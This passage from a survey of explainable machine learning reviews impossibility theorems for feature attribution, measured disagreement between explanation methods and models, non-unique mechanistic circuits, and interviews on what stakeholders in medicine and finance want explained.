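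The interventional version also has a weakness. Calculating it requires running the model on an applicant with a high income and low savings, and no such applicant exists in the records. This is harmless for a one-line rule, but a large network may give almost any output for a combination absent from its training data, and its attributions would then depend partly on meaningless outputs. Sarpong and Commey point out that the two versions agree when features are independent, which incomes and savings rarely are. They conclude more generally that no attribution method is "assumption-free", and they ask researchers to report the value function along with the attributions.

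### Attributions that cannot beat guessing

Choosing the interventional version gives the applicant the right answer about savings, but it doesn't make Shapley values a reliable guide to what she should change. Shapley values and integrated gradients share two properties that limit what anyone can infer from them. Both compare the input x with a *baseline*, which is one or more reference examples. They are *complete*, meaning that the attributions add up to the model's output minus its average output on the baseline:

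φ₁ + φ₂ + … + φₚ = f(x) − average of f over the baseline.

They are also *linear*, meaning here that if a model adds up separate functions of each feature, each feature gets the same attribution as it would if its own function were the whole model.

Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) prove in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* that attributions with both of these properties may carry no information about how a model behaves near the input they explain, even though the properties sound desirable.

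Even in a model with one feature, an attribution may not show whether increasing that feature raises the output. For an input of x = 1 and a baseline of x = 0, completeness requires the attribution to equal f(1) − f(0). The models f(x) = x and f(x) = x² both output 0 at x = 0 and 1 at x = 1. So does a third model that rises in a straight line from 0 to 1.5 at x = 0.5, then falls with a slope of −1. The attribution is therefore 1 for all three, but if x rises to 1.1, their outputs become 1.1, 1.21 and 0.9. Someone who takes a positive attribution to mean that increasing the feature raises the output will be wrong about the third model.

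The theorem generalises this. Pick an input, a feature and a distance δ, and then any two ways the output might behave as that feature moves by up to δ while the others stay put, such as rising and falling. A person sees only the attributions and has to decide which behaviour the model has. Let specificity be her chance of recognising the first behaviour and sensitivity her chance of recognising the second, each measured on the model that gives her the most trouble. Then, whatever rule she uses,

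specificity + sensitivity ≤ 1.

Someone who ignores the attributions and flips a coin scores exactly 1.

Besides completeness and linearity, the theorem requires that the feature vary continuously around its present value and that the baseline include values further away than δ. The family of possible models must also be rich enough to combine the chosen local behaviour with straight-line pieces elsewhere. Neural networks of reasonable size meet this last condition, but linear models do not. The theorem does not cover the loan model, whose features are 0s and 1s, although Bilodeau and colleagues expect a similar result for discrete features that take more than a few values.

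The proof relies on the baseline, because completeness makes the attribution depend on the model's outputs far from x. One can therefore keep the model the same near x and change it elsewhere to give the attribution any value. Two models with opposite local behaviours can then have the same attribution, and no rule that uses only the attribution can tell them apart. Han and colleagues had shown that an explanation fails over some neighbourhood, possibly a remote one, whereas this proof shows a failure in the neighbourhood the person is asking about.

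To address the objection that ordinary training rarely produces such awkward models, Bilodeau and colleagues consider the family f(x) = axⁿ − x at x = 1, which is far too simple for the theorem to apply. Here n is at least 2 and a is drawn from a bell curve around zero. For a suitable baseline, the sign of a complete and linear attribution still disagrees with the direction of the slope in 25% to 50% of these models.

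They also trained ten neural networks on each of eight standard datasets and tested whether explanation methods could tell if raising or lowering a feature would increase the output, and if the output was sensitive to the feature at all. Shapley values and integrated gradients were close to guessing in almost every experiment. The gradient, SmoothGrad and LIME sometimes did much better on tabular data, but were also about as good as guessing on images. These experiments are better evidence than the theorem of how the methods perform in practice, though the networks for tabular data were small.

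Bilodeau and colleagues recommend that people first define the task concretely and then query the model directly. They prove that the gradient is reliable for small enough changes to the input. For larger changes, a person can run the model on many altered inputs. One of their examples tests whether changing ten pixels where a watermark appears on an X-ray by 5% can move the output by more than 1%. If the output can't change faster than a known rate, about 20,000 runs of the model will detect such sensitivity more than 90% of the time and never raise a false alarm. The method is crude, and in the worst case the number of runs it needs grows exponentially with the number of pixels, but it directly tests the behavior the person wants to know about.

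### Rankings that change with retraining

Many people don't need exact attributions and only want to know which features matter most. *The Attribution Impossibility*, a preprint by independent researchers Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026), argues that even this is too much to expect when features are *collinear*, meaning strongly correlated. It focuses on what happens when someone retrains the model.

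They start from a number for each feature's overall importance in a model, such as the average size of its Shapley values, and define three properties of a ranking:

- *Faithful*: if feature j has a higher importance number than feature k in a model, the ranking puts j above k.
- *Stable*: the ranking is the same for every model that the training procedure might produce.
- *Complete*: the ranking orders every pair of features, with no ties.

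"Complete" here is unrelated to whether attributions add up to the output. "Faithful" also has a narrower meaning than usual, because its definition takes the importance numbers as given.

The theorem is that no ranking can be faithful, complete and stable if retraining can produce one model in which j matters more than k and another in which k matters more than j. The case of the bank's two candidate models is essentially the whole proof. Income comes first in the income model and savings in the savings model. A complete ranking must put one above the other, and a stable ranking must use the same order for both models, so a ranking that is both complete and stable is unfaithful to one of the models.

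Caraker and colleagues checked the main theorem and about 300 related results in Lean, a program that verifies each step of a formal proof. Lean can confirm that the conclusion follows from the assumptions, but not that the assumptions hold for real models. The theorem's crucial assumption is that retraining reverses the order of the features' importance. Collinearity alone doesn't guarantee this, although the paper's subtitle suggests that it does. In real data from the lender Lending Club, Caraker and colleagues found three correlated pairs of features but no unstable pairs, because one feature in each pair was clearly more important.

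To find out how common reversals are, they surveyed 77 public datasets. They trained 20 models on each, changing only the random seed, and looked at pairs of features with a correlation above 0.5. They called a dataset unstable if, for at least one such pair, the less common order appeared in at least 3 of the 20 models (more than 10%). Of the 77 datasets, 52 (68%) were unstable, including 35% of those with fewer than 20 features and 93% of those with 20 or more.

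The 68% is the share of datasets with a reversal anywhere in the ranking, even between two features near the bottom. Caraker and colleagues misdescribe it in their introduction, where they write that the "most important feature" changes in 68% of the datasets. A dataset with more features also has more pairs that might reverse, which must explain part of the increase from 35% to 93%.

They call the 68% a conservative lower bound because 20 models are too few to catch many borderline cases. But the survey can also overcount instability. By their calculation, a pair whose less common order truly occurs only 5% of the time still has a 7.5% chance of being counted as unstable, and some datasets have dozens of pairs. The survey supports the claim that reversals somewhere in a ranking are common, but it is less clear how often they affect anything that matters.

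Differences between models' explanations could matter a great deal in a loan refusal notice. Caraker and colleagues simulated 10,000 applications with five correlated kinds of income, such as salary and bonus, and trained 25 models. Of the 6,602 applicants refused, 43.2% would have received a different main reason depending on the model used.

Their remedy, DASH, is to train many models, average each feature's importance across them, and report a tie between two features when neither average is clearly higher. The resulting ranking is more stable but no longer complete. In a test on artificial data, averaging over 25 models cut the rate of reversals from 16–19% to 3–4%. The bank could keep its model and change only the explanation.

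The remedy of averaging over the income model and the savings model makes the two features equally important, which is a fair summary of what the bank's data can support. But it misleads as an explanation of why the income model refused the applicant, just as the conditional Shapley values did. Caraker and colleagues accept that their theorem concerns the set of models that training could produce, not a single model in use. A fixed model can have a definite ranking of features once someone has chosen how to measure importance.

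They are less careful about earlier work. They report that Bilodeau and colleagues proved that completeness and linearity "cannot coexist", but Shapley values and integrated gradients have both properties. Bilodeau and colleagues' theorem concerns what goes wrong when a method has both. Sarpong and Commey also describe the theorem loosely, as a proof that no attribution method can satisfy a small set of reasonable requirements.

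### What the reader has to bring

These theorems compare explanations with models but don't consider the person reading the explanations. In *Machine Explanations and Human Understanding*, Chen, Feng and colleagues (2022) distinguish three things that this person might understand: the task (the right answer for each case), the model (the answer it gives), and the model's error (whether the two answers differ).

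Chen and colleagues draw a causal diagram, with an arrow from each thing to whatever it influences. Standard methods derive explanations from the model alone, so the explanation has an arrow from the model but none from the true answer. The diagram also includes the person's *intuitions*, meaning what she knows or believes about the task, such as where the prostate is on a scan. At first, nothing connects these intuitions to the explanation.

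They prove two theorems about this diagram. If the person hasn't seen the model's prediction, an explanation can help her work out what it will be. Once she has seen it, an explanation can't improve her grasp of the task or of the model's error unless one assumes something about her intuitions. Without such an assumption, therefore, a person and a model working together can't do better than whichever of them does better alone.

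Chen and colleagues argue that, given the case and the model, the explanation is independent of the true answer. They also assume that the model's prediction is already the best it can give, so an explanation cannot reveal anything in the model that would improve it. A person with no relevant knowledge can then do no better than accept the prediction.

Their example is an alien who knows no human language and has to sort articles by topic. An explanation highlights the word "basketball" in an article the model labelled as sport. The alien can learn that the model associates this string of symbols with sport, but not whether the association makes sense, so it can't notice a mistake. A human reader can, because she knows what basketball is. Similarly, a heatmap that highlights the corner label on a chest X-ray warns a doctor only because she already knows that pneumonia isn't found there.

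Intuitions can also be wrong. Chen and colleagues discuss a model for detecting fake hotel reviews that treats the word "Chicago" as important. They first suggest that a person's intuition could reveal an error here, since the name of a city seems irrelevant to whether a review is honest. Later they explain that the word may be a real clue, because the reviews were about hotels in Chicago and people who invent a stay are less likely to give specific details, such as the street. A reader who trusted her first intuition would reject some correct predictions, but she could learn something new about fake reviews by working out why the word matters. The theorem establishes that explanations need intuitions to be useful for the task, but not that any particular intuition will help.

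Confidence scores are hard to reconcile with the theorem. They come from the model alone, yet in Chapagai and colleagues' study they predicted errors better than chance. Someone who knows that low confidence often goes with error can use the scores without knowing any anatomy. Chen and colleagues could reply that this knowledge is itself an assumption about the person, but it hardly fits their definition of a task-specific assumption. Their result about teamwork is less open to this objection. If there are only two possible answers and the model's confidence is well calibrated, someone with no other information should still choose the answer the model rates as more likely.

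The proof covers only a person's understanding of single cases, and only explanations derived from the model alone. Chen and colleagues suggest adding information about the task, for example that the model has been right 90% of the time when "Chicago" was an important feature. Even the alien could then learn something about when to trust the model.

### Fixing the question

Together these results show that no single method can answer every question about a model, at least for models too complicated to serve as their own explanation. Gradients and integrated gradients suit different questions because they describe the model over different inputs, and improving either method will not remove that difference.

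But the proofs don't make correctness subjective. Each limit on a method rests on a comparison with something definite, such as the model's outputs over a stated neighbourhood. Anyone with access to the bank's model can check how more savings alone would have affected the applicant's result by submitting an application with an income of 0 and savings of 1. Even the two sets of Shapley values don't contradict each other, since the bank's rule and its records together determine both. Someone who believes a model has one complete and true account can therefore accept every theorem here.

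Bilodeau and colleagues' approach of querying the model is arguably a universal method, since with enough queries it can in principle answer any question about the model's behaviour that is precise enough to test. It gives a different answer to each question, though, and someone still has to decide which question to ask.

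## How far explanations disagree when measured

The proofs show that explanations of a model can differ, but not how often they do in practice. To find out, researchers have compared several methods on one model, one method on several models, and competing accounts of what happens inside a single network.

### One model, several methods

In *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022) first asked 25 data scientists at three American companies what they would count as a disagreement between explanations. Of the 25, 22 almost always ran more than one explanation method on the same prediction, and 21 had often seen the results conflict. They did not mind if the raw numbers differed, since 24 thought numbers from different methods were not comparable. They cared about which features ranked highest, in what order, and whether each one pushed the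 prediction up or down. One had seen a bankruptcy count towards refusing a loan in one explanation and against refusing it in another.

Krishna and colleagues turned these answers into six measures. The simplest compares the k most important features in two explanations:

feature agreement = (number of features on both lists) / k.

*Rank agreement* counts a shared feature only if it has the same position on both lists, *sign agreement* only if it pushes the prediction in the same direction in both explanations, and *signed rank agreement* only if both are true. The other two measures compare rankings of a set of features the user chooses. *Pairwise rank agreement* is the share of pairs that both explanations put in the same order, and *rank correlation* runs from 1 for identical rankings to −1 for reversed ones. Suppose one explanation of a loan refusal ranks income first, debts second and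 age third, and another ranks debts first, income second and age third. Their feature agreement is 1, their rank agreement is 1/3, their pairwise rank agreement is 2/3 and their rank correlation is 0.5.

They took six of the eight methods that fit Han and colleagues' recipe and applied them to models for four datasets: 4,937 defendants with COMPAS scores, 1,000 German loan applicants, a large set of news sentences, and the ImageNet photographs. On a neural network trained on the COMPAS data, the gradient agreed closely with SmoothGrad, and gradient × input agreed closely with integrated gradients, but the methods in one pair disagreed with those in the other. This is expected under the recipe, because the two pairs alter the input in different ways. For 14 of the 15 pairs of methods, the rank correlation was negative for at least several defendants.

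Some of the scores need a chance baseline. The COMPAS data have only seven features, and Krishna and colleagues compared the top five, so any two explanations share at least three. Two random sets of five would share about 3.6 on average, a feature agreement of 0.71. Krishna and colleagues count anything below 0.75 as a non-trivial disagreement, so random explanations would fall just short of that cutoff on average. On rank agreement, random rankings of the seven features would score only about 0.14.

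Disagreement was worse for text, where each word is a feature. Rank agreement over the top 11 words was below 0.1 for most pairs of methods. On photographs, LIME and KernelSHAP, which scored patches of the image, had a rank correlation of 0.90, while integrated gradients and SmoothGrad, which scored single pixels, had a rank correlation of 0.001. LIME and KernelSHAP may have agreed more because patches make agreement easier or because the two methods are more alike, and the experiment does not separate these possibilities.

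Krishna and colleagues then showed 25 people, 12 of whom had also been interviewed, five pairs of explanations for predictions by the COMPAS network and asked which explanation in each pair they would rely on. The researchers chose pairs that conflicted strongly, so this study does not measure how common conflict is. Participants chose KernelSHAP 66.7% of the time and gradient × input only 7.0%. About a third of the reasons they gave concerned a method's theory or how recently it was published. Another 32% concerned how well an explanation matched the participant's intuition, which favors plausible explanations. About 23% were that LIME and SHAP suit tabular data.

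Of the 14 participants who had met such conflicts in their own work, seven used personal rules of thumb, such as picking a favourite method, five had no clear way of deciding, and two tried to measure which explanation was more faithful. The often-repeated figure that 86% of practitioners rely on ad hoc rules or are unsure therefore comes from 12 people out of 14. Measuring faithfulness is the best of these strategies, but it still requires choosing a metric. *The Disagreement Problem in Faithfulness Metrics* points out that there are many, and that users can be just as unsure which to apply.

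### Disagreement or different questions?

Sarpong and Commey argue that the question of which of two conflicting attributions is correct is usually "ill-posed", because the methods compute different quantities. They trace the differences to five choices.

| Choice | Question it answers | Methods affected |
|---|---|---|
| Value function | What does it mean for a feature to be absent? | SHAP and its variants |
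| Reference | What is the input compared with? | Integrated gradients, DeepLIFT |
| Path | Which route leads from the reference to the input? | Integrated gradients |
| Perturbation distribution | Which altered inputs count as nearby? | LIME, occlusion |
| Conservation rule | What quantity passes back through the network? | LRP, DeepLIFT |

The last row covers methods that distribute the output score backwards, layer by layer, to the input features.

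Just one of these choices can change the main reason for a refusal. Suppose a bank's score is income plus twice savings, both in thousands of pounds, and an applicant earns 20 and has saved 5. Compared with the average applicant, who earns 30 and has saved 8, her income lowers her score by 10 points and her savings lower it by 6. Compared with the average approved applicant, who earns 32 and has saved 15, her income lowers it by 12 points and her savings by 20. The main reason changes from income to savings, although the model, the applicant and the method are the same.

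An analyst can use the five choices to tell a real conflict from a mismatch in settings. She should first check that both explanations concern the same output, since one program may explain a probability and the other a raw score. She can then write down the five choices for each method, leaving out those that don't apply, and rerun one method with the other's settings wherever possible. If the conflict disappears, the settings caused it, and she needs to decide which settings fit the question she was asked. If it persists, she should look for sampling noise or a bug before concluding that anything deeper is wrong. Some methods should agree. KernelSHAP, for example, estimates Shapley values, so if its answers keep differing from an exact calculation with the same value function, at least one of the programs is wrong.

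Krishna and colleagues ran the sampling methods until more samples made no significant difference, or with far more samples than usual, so sampling noise probably explains little of the disagreement they measured. Most of it likely reflects differences in what the methods compute. That makes the disagreement less alarming to a theorist, but not to a data scientist who takes all six outputs as answers to "which features mattered?"

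### Looking for regions of agreement

Herbinger, Laberge and colleagues (2026), in *GRANITE*, accept that methods differ by design and look for groups of inputs where the differences stop mattering. They attribute disagreement to two features of models and data: *interactions*, where the effect of one feature depends on the value of another, and dependencies, where features are correlated. Their toy model has both:

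f = 3x₁x₂ + x₃ + 2x₄.

Here x₁ follows a bell curve centered on zero, x₂ and x₃ are each −1 or 1 with equal probability, and x₄ follows a bell curve centered on the value of x₃.

For an input with x₁ = 1 and x₂ = 1, a method that measures the effect of x₁ by itself averages over both values of x₂, so the contributions of 3 and −3 cancel and x₁ gets 0. A method that measures what x₁ adds once the other features are known gives it 3. Shapley values split the joint effect between x₁ and x₂, so x₁ gets 1.5. If we consider only inputs with x₂ = 1, however, the first term is 3x₁, and all three methods give 3.

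Similarly, explanations can differ in how they treat dependencies between features. For x₄ = 1, a method that breaks the link between x₄ and x₃ gives x₄ an effect of 2. A method that keeps the link also counts the information x₄ carries about x₃, so the effect rises to about 2.76. The two methods agree among inputs with x₃ = 1, because x₃ is already known and x₄ adds no information about it.

GRANITE searches for such regions automatically. It splits the inputs repeatedly, as a decision tree does, to reduce the average difference between two chosen explanations. Herbinger and colleagues want the regions to be few and easy to describe, so a person can read them as part of the explanation.

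Methods can agree in this way and still leave out what someone wants to know. In the earlier example, the bank's model uses only income, and its records always pair low income with low savings. If we split the applicants by income, everyone in each group gets the same decision. Every method then gives both features zero within each group, and only the split explains why decisions differ. But splitting by savings produces the same groups and the same perfect agreement, so the auditor can't learn from that agreement what they need to find out, which is that the model uses income and ignores savings.

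*Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) adds agreement between explanation methods to the model's training objective, so that developers can control how much the methods disagree. This may be convenient for developers who use explanations as one debugging signal among several. But the explanations then describe a different model than training for accuracy alone would have produced, and two methods can agree while both fail to detect the same shortcut in the model.

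The choice of explanation method also affects comparisons between models. In *Explanation Stability Is a Property of the Model–Method Pair, Not the Model*, Elangovan and Ting (2026) trained three chest X-ray networks, all of which finished with an AUC above 0.99. They compared each network's heatmaps from an early and a late stage of training, using 2,430 images that all three networks classified correctly at both stages. The scores below measure the overlap between the early and late highlighted areas, where 1 means no change.

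| Network | LayerCAM heatmaps | Grad-CAM++ heatmaps |
|---|---|---|
| InceptionV3 | 0.777 | 0.643 |
| DenseNet201 | 0.699 | 0.690 |
| ResNet50V2 | 0.519 | 0.383 |

A hospital that wanted the network with the steadiest explanations would choose InceptionV3 under one explanation method and DenseNet201 under the other. Elangovan and Ting overstate this difference when they call it a complete reversal, because ResNet50V2 comes last under both methods. They recommend that anyone who claims a model's explanations are stable should say which method produced them or test several, which seems right.

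### One task, several models

Caraker and colleagues found that explanations can change when only the random seed changes. In *Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation*, Thackshanaramana (2026) changed the kind of model, training four tree-based models and one linear model, a logistic regression, on each of 24 datasets with three random seeds. Thackshanaramana then compared the models' Shapley values on the test cases where all five made the same prediction, about 68% of the total. The rank correlation was below 0.5 in 35.4% of 93,510 comparisons. It averaged 0.676 between two tree-based models and 0.415 between a tree-based model and the linear one.

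In 76.8% of comparisons, the two models did not have the same three most important features. XGBoost (a tree-based model) and logistic regression predicted the same income bracket for each of 200 people, but the top features for XGBoost were marital status, relationship and occupation, while those for logistic regression were education, sex and age. An auditor looking for sex discrimination would see a warning sign in the explanations for logistic regression but not in those for XGBoost.

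Models can agree on every answer and still have very different explanations. One cause is that a prediction here is only a label, while Shapley values explain the score behind it. Two models can both output "high risk" with quite different scores. Another cause is that the models agree on real cases, but the attribution method also runs them on altered cases that may never occur. The bank's income model and savings model therefore have different interventional Shapley values even though they agree about every past applicant. If two models gave the same score to every possible input, the same attribution method with the same settings would have to give them identical explanations.

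Thackshanaramana also presents a theorem that the gap between trees and linear models persists even with unlimited data if the true pattern contains an interaction. A linear model cannot represent an interaction, so its Shapley values cannot reflect one either. Thackshanaramana claims that virtually every real dataset with correlated features meets the theorem's condition, but features can be correlated without interacting. The bank's incomes and savings, for example, are perfectly correlated, yet its rule contains no interaction.

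The experiments support a weaker conclusion than the one in the title. The models agree only on the selected cases, and their accuracy differs slightly, averaging 79.2% for logistic regression and 82.7% for XGBoost. The study presents one test as its central result. On the same training data, XGBoost models with different seeds had a correlation of exactly 1, while XGBoost and logistic regression averaged 0.369. But XGBoost's default settings involve no random sampling, so if the test used them, the XGBoost models would normally be identical regardless of seed.

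The study may also have the kind of mismatch that Sarpong and Commey warn about, because it computed Shapley values with one algorithm for trees and another for logistic regression. These algorithms can differ in how they treat absent features and in which output they explain. When Thackshanaramana repeated the comparison on five datasets with LIME, the gap between tree–tree and tree–linear agreement fell from 0.261 to 0.078. Thackshanaramana attributes the drop to LIME's linear approximations, which is plausible, but some of the original gap may have come from using two different Shapley algorithms.

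A further comparison added neural networks.

| Models compared | Average rank correlation | Share below 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Linear and linear | 0.827 | 6.7% |
| Tree and tree | 0.717 | 10.0% |
| Neural and neural | 0.552 | 34.4% |
| Linear and tree | 0.525 | 40.1% |
| Neural and tree | 0.509 | 48.8% |
| Linear and neural | 0.509 | 46.9% |

The explanations of two neural networks agreed barely more than those of a neural network and a tree. So the kind of model matters, but it cannot be the only thing that determines the explanation.

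Thackshanaramana proposes a reliability score for each case, calculated as the average agreement between the explanations of all pairs of models that make the same prediction. When the score was above 0.7, the explanation from a model left out of the calculation agreed with the others 89.2% of the time, compared with 34.1% when the score was below 0.5. Thackshanaramana recommends that institutions not report any single model's explanation as the official reason when the score is low. This is sensible if the explanation is meant to describe crime or credit in general, but not if a defendant wants to know why the model the court used rated him high-risk.

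### Inside the network

All of these comparisons treat the model as a function from inputs to outputs. *Mechanistic interpretability* is the attempt to look inside a network, recover the algorithm it runs, and locate that algorithm among its neurons. One might hope this would settle which explanation is right, since the network presumably computes its outputs in only one way.

*Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (Méloux, Portet and colleagues, 2025) tested this hope on networks small enough to check almost every candidate explanation. Their main example has two hidden layers of three neurons each and is trained to compute XOR, which outputs 1 if exactly one of its two inputs is 1. Several combinations of simpler logic gates compute XOR, including "A or B, but not both" and "A without B, or B without A". Méloux and colleagues asked which combination the network used, and where.

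One strategy for explaining the network is to first find a circuit that still gives the right outputs when the rest of the network is removed, and then work out what each neuron in the circuit computes. In this network, 85 circuits reproduced XOR perfectly. Each had on average 535.8 valid interpretations in terms of logic gates, for a total of 45,543.

One circuit can have several interpretations that all fit it perfectly, even if the circuit is a single neuron. Suppose a neuron adds two inputs, A and B, each of which is 0 or 1, so its activity is 0, 1 or 2. The neuron computes "A or B" if we treat any activity above 0 as "on", and "A and B" if we treat only activity above 1 as "on".

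The other strategy starts with a candidate algorithm and looks for neurons that could carry it out. To test a match, researchers run the network on one input, replace the activity of the chosen neurons with their activity on another input, and check whether the output changes as the algorithm predicts. Méloux and colleagues tried only two algorithms for XOR on this network, and both passed the test perfectly, in a total of 159 different places.

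As the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of explanations rose from 38 to 910,000 with the circuit-first strategy, and from 8 to 3,700 with the algorithm-first strategy. No network had exactly one circuit interpretation. These figures leave out networks where the search found no valid explanation, and they undercount the explanations for the other networks because the team skipped the largest circuits. Training a network to compute several logic gates at once reduced the number of explanations, but the decline levelled off after four gates.

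The huge totals overstate how many substantially different explanations there are. The circuit test does not exclude a circuit that only adds an idle neuron to another circuit, and Méloux and colleagues count the same algorithm in two places as two incompatible explanations. XOR also has only four possible inputs, apart from added noise, so a candidate explanation has few chances to fail. The most important result is that two different algorithms passed a demanding causal test on the same network.

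### Neuron groups in language models

Large language models have too many neurons for anyone to check every circuit, so Yavuz (2026), in *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*, studied a narrower question that can be answered exhaustively. The interpretability company Goodfire had changed the language model Qwen3-32B's answer to a riddle about *The Lion King* from "Scar" to "Simba" by removing 18 neurons. Removing 18 random neurons had little effect. Yavuz asked whether such a group is the only one that could produce the change, and how much of the group is needed.

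Yavuz used three smaller models and questions that take two steps to answer, such as going from *The Lion King* to its main character, Simba, and then from Simba to Scar. For each question, Yavuz selected 12 influential neurons and set their activity to what it is when the model answers only the first step. In 28 of 32 cases, the model then preferred the first-step answer, such as Simba. Doing the same to 12 random neurons never had this effect. Yavuz then tested all 4,096 subsets of each group of 12.

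Changing the answer rarely required the whole group of neurons. On the *Lion King* question, four neurons were enough in one model, seven in another and eight in the third. For some other questions, a single neuron was enough. In 17 of the 28 cases, two subsets with no neuron in common could each change the answer.

These alternatives were more common when the model was less confident. Yavuz measured confidence as the margin between the model's scores for the right answer and for the first-step answer. Separate alternatives existed in 13 of the 15 cases with a margin below 4, but in only 4 of the 13 with a larger margin. Yavuz calls the finding exploratory because the cut-off of 4 came from looking at the results for one of the models, and because the low-margin and high-margin cases involved different questions.

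The pattern may have a simple arithmetical cause. Yavuz found that the neurons' effects roughly add up. Suppose 12 neurons can together reduce the margin by 8, and we divide them into two groups that each reduce it by 4. Either group can overturn an answer with a margin of 3, but neither can overturn one with a margin of 6. Confident answers would then have fewer alternatives even if the model worked the same way in both cases. Yavuz also selected only 12 neurons out of thousands, so a confident answer with no alternatives among those 12 may have some among the rest.

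### Whether there is a single mechanism after all

Stricter tests can help, as another of Yavuz's experiments shows. In a small model that answered questions about capital cities, switching off 12 selected neurons cut the margin for the right answer by 27%, while switching off random neurons had almost no effect. By that comparison, which is the usual standard, the 12 neurons looked like part of the explanation. But when Yavuz replaced their activity with their activity on questions about other capitals, the answers barely changed. The neurons seemed to supply a nearly constant signal that the model needed for any such question, and there was no sign that they carried information about Paris in particular.

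Méloux and colleagues consider several stricter standards for circuits. Preferring the smallest circuit still left more than one candidate in their experiments, and they doubt that one extra neuron is a good reason to reject a completely different explanation. They find it more promising to require that an explanation account for the whole network, with a causal reason for each part it leaves out. This would probably eliminate many of the 45,543 candidates, but nobody has shown that it would leave only one.

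Another response is that the surviving explanations may not conflict. The neuron that adds its inputs separates "A or B" from the rest, and it also separates "A and B" from the rest. If it is described as an adder, both readings can be accepted as partial descriptions of one mechanism. Similarly, if a network contains two working copies of an algorithm, each copy is part of the complete account. Méloux and colleagues accept that explanations at different levels of detail can coexist, so they compare only explanations with the same aim and the same vocabulary of logic gates. But that vocabulary may be too coarse for a neuron with three levels of activity, in which case the several answers result from the choice of vocabulary.

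Each of these networks has definite weights and a definite activity for each input, so the claim that there is one truth about each network still holds. But passing the tests doesn't show that a circuit is how the network does the task, so a researcher who stops at the first circuit that works has no grounds for calling it the explanation.

Méloux and colleagues also ask whether uniqueness matters, since an explanation might be good enough if it lets people predict or control the network. None of these experiments measured whether an explanation helped a person do either. Krishna and colleagues had participants choose between conflicting explanations, but didn't then give them a decision that could be right or wrong. Agreement scores are a poor substitute for such a test, because two explanations with a rank correlation of 0.4 may both contain what a refused applicant needs to know, while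 two that match on nine features out of ten may differ only on whether the model used her sex.

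## What different stakeholders say they need

The stakeholder argument against a universal explanation depends on different people asking different questions about a model. Preece and colleagues assumed that they do, based on their knowledge of the field. Other researchers have since interviewed or surveyed people who build or use AI systems to find out what they want explained.

### A COVID-19 model and its four audiences

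During the pandemic, a Nordic start-up developed LungX, a model that analyzes chest X-rays to help hospitals plan intensive care for COVID-19 patients. LungX checks for six abnormalities, such as fluid around the lungs. It also scores how many of 12 lung zones the disease has affected and gives each patient a low, medium or high priority.

Gerlings, Jensen and Shollo (2021), in *Explainable AI, but explainable to whom?*, followed the project for six months. They interviewed seven employees, two of them twice, and sorted the concerns by the stakeholder group each involved.

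| Group | Members | What the group wants to know |
|---|---|---|
| Development team | People who write the software, prepare the data and test the model | Whether the model marks the right parts of a scan, and what the training images contain |
| Subject experts | Clinicians who label scans, and hospital specialists who check the results | Whether the labels and outputs are medically correct |
| Decision makers | Radiologists, intensive-care doctors and other hospital staff | Why the model flags a region, what its scores mean, how far to rely on it and who is liable for mistakes |
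| Audience | Patients | What lies behind a decision about their care, so that they can object to it |

After talking to clinicians in several countries, the team replaced its heatmaps with boxes drawn around each abnormality. The chief technology officer expected that a radiologist shown a 95% chance of fluid around the lungs would ask why, and he regarded the box as the answer.

A box shows where the model found something but not why. One employee who labelled scans said that a colleague who diagnoses pneumonia can give his reasons, but "I can't really ask the network". Labelling staff also wanted to know the threshold at which the model classifies a scan as abnormal, so they could account for it in their own decisions. The interface showed neither the threshold nor the model's confidence.

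Gerlings and colleagues conclude that the closer people work to a model, the more accurate an explanation they need. Patients can give up some accuracy for an explanation they understand, while doctors need one that is both accurate and understandable.

The evidence for these needs is weak, because no hospital had used LungX yet and the researchers interviewed neither patients nor the radiologists and intensive-care doctors who would use it. The study reports only what the start-up's employees believed these groups needed, so it is better evidence of the company's views than of the groups' needs. When they discussed patients, the employees talked mostly about the harm a wrong diagnosis could do and said little about explanations.

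The groups in the table may be too broad. "Decision makers", for example, includes both experienced radiologists and junior doctors in emergency departments. The product owner thought an experienced radiologist would need little help finding common abnormalities and would mainly want a quick score. A junior doctor might need help finding the abnormality.

### Twenty interviews in finance

Between April and November 2025, Evite, Svetlova and Bucur interviewed 20 people who worked with AI in banks, consultancies, AI vendors and similar firms for *Trade-offs in Financial AI* (2025). The researchers asked each person to rank accuracy, ease of understanding, compliance, cost and speed, and to justify the order.

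According to a preprint that has not yet passed peer review, finance professionals treat accuracy and compliance as conditions that any system must meet. Ease of understanding then determines whether people use the system and can defend its results. Cost and speed limit what is feasible.

People in different roles wanted different amounts of detail. A project manager at an AI vendor, who certifies AI systems, said an end user needs only something like "no, because your balance is too low". Developers and auditors have to trace the decision back through earlier steps, and their explanations become more technical the further back they go.

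A developer at a bank showed his business colleagues plots of Shapley values for a credit model. They couldn't follow the plots because they were used to regression coefficients, so he sorted the features by hand into those with linear, inverse or complex effects. His colleagues could use these categories, though they could learn little from "complex" except that the effect had no simple pattern.

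Another participant used a language model to put Shapley values into plain words. An executive at a different vendor warned that such text may have little to do with the actual input, and said people have to keep checking it by hand. Rewording an explanation to make it acceptable to one audience can therefore also make it unfaithful.

Roles also differed in how long they could wait. One project manager was happy to start a job in the evening and read the results in the morning. Customer-service staff work to strict time limits, and another project manager expected them to ignore any tool that took an hour.

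Evite and colleagues deliberately did not analyze the rankings statistically. They had recruited participants through their own network and referrals, mostly in Europe. Such a sample can show that a need exists, but not how common it is. The sample also included no bank customers or outside regulators. The two participants listed as regulators did that work inside their own companies.

### Different needs in the same role

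If people in the same role want different things, designing one explanation per role will not satisfy them. Paterakis, Castellani and colleagues (2025) propose such a design in *A Comprehensive Perspective on Explainable AI across the Machine Learning Workflow*. They compiled 112 questions that users may have about a machine-learning project and matched explanations to three types of user: domain experts, data analysts and data scientists.

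In the finance interviews, one technical project manager ranked compliance first, while another at the same bank ranked it last. The second manager was working on a prototype that already restricted what information it could give out, so she had little reason to worry about compliance.

The two managers may disagree less than their rankings suggest. The one who put compliance first called it "a given anyhow", and Evite and colleagues report that people who ranked it low often saw it as a given too. If people can rank an item high or low for the same reason, the ranking is a poor measure of how much they care about it.

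Two project managers needed different explanations because they used different systems. One, at a second bank, considered accuracy a "solved problem" because the models his bank was allowed to use were stable and predictable. The other, who ranked compliance first, worked with a system that answers questions from documents, and he wanted to know whether each answer really came from the source.

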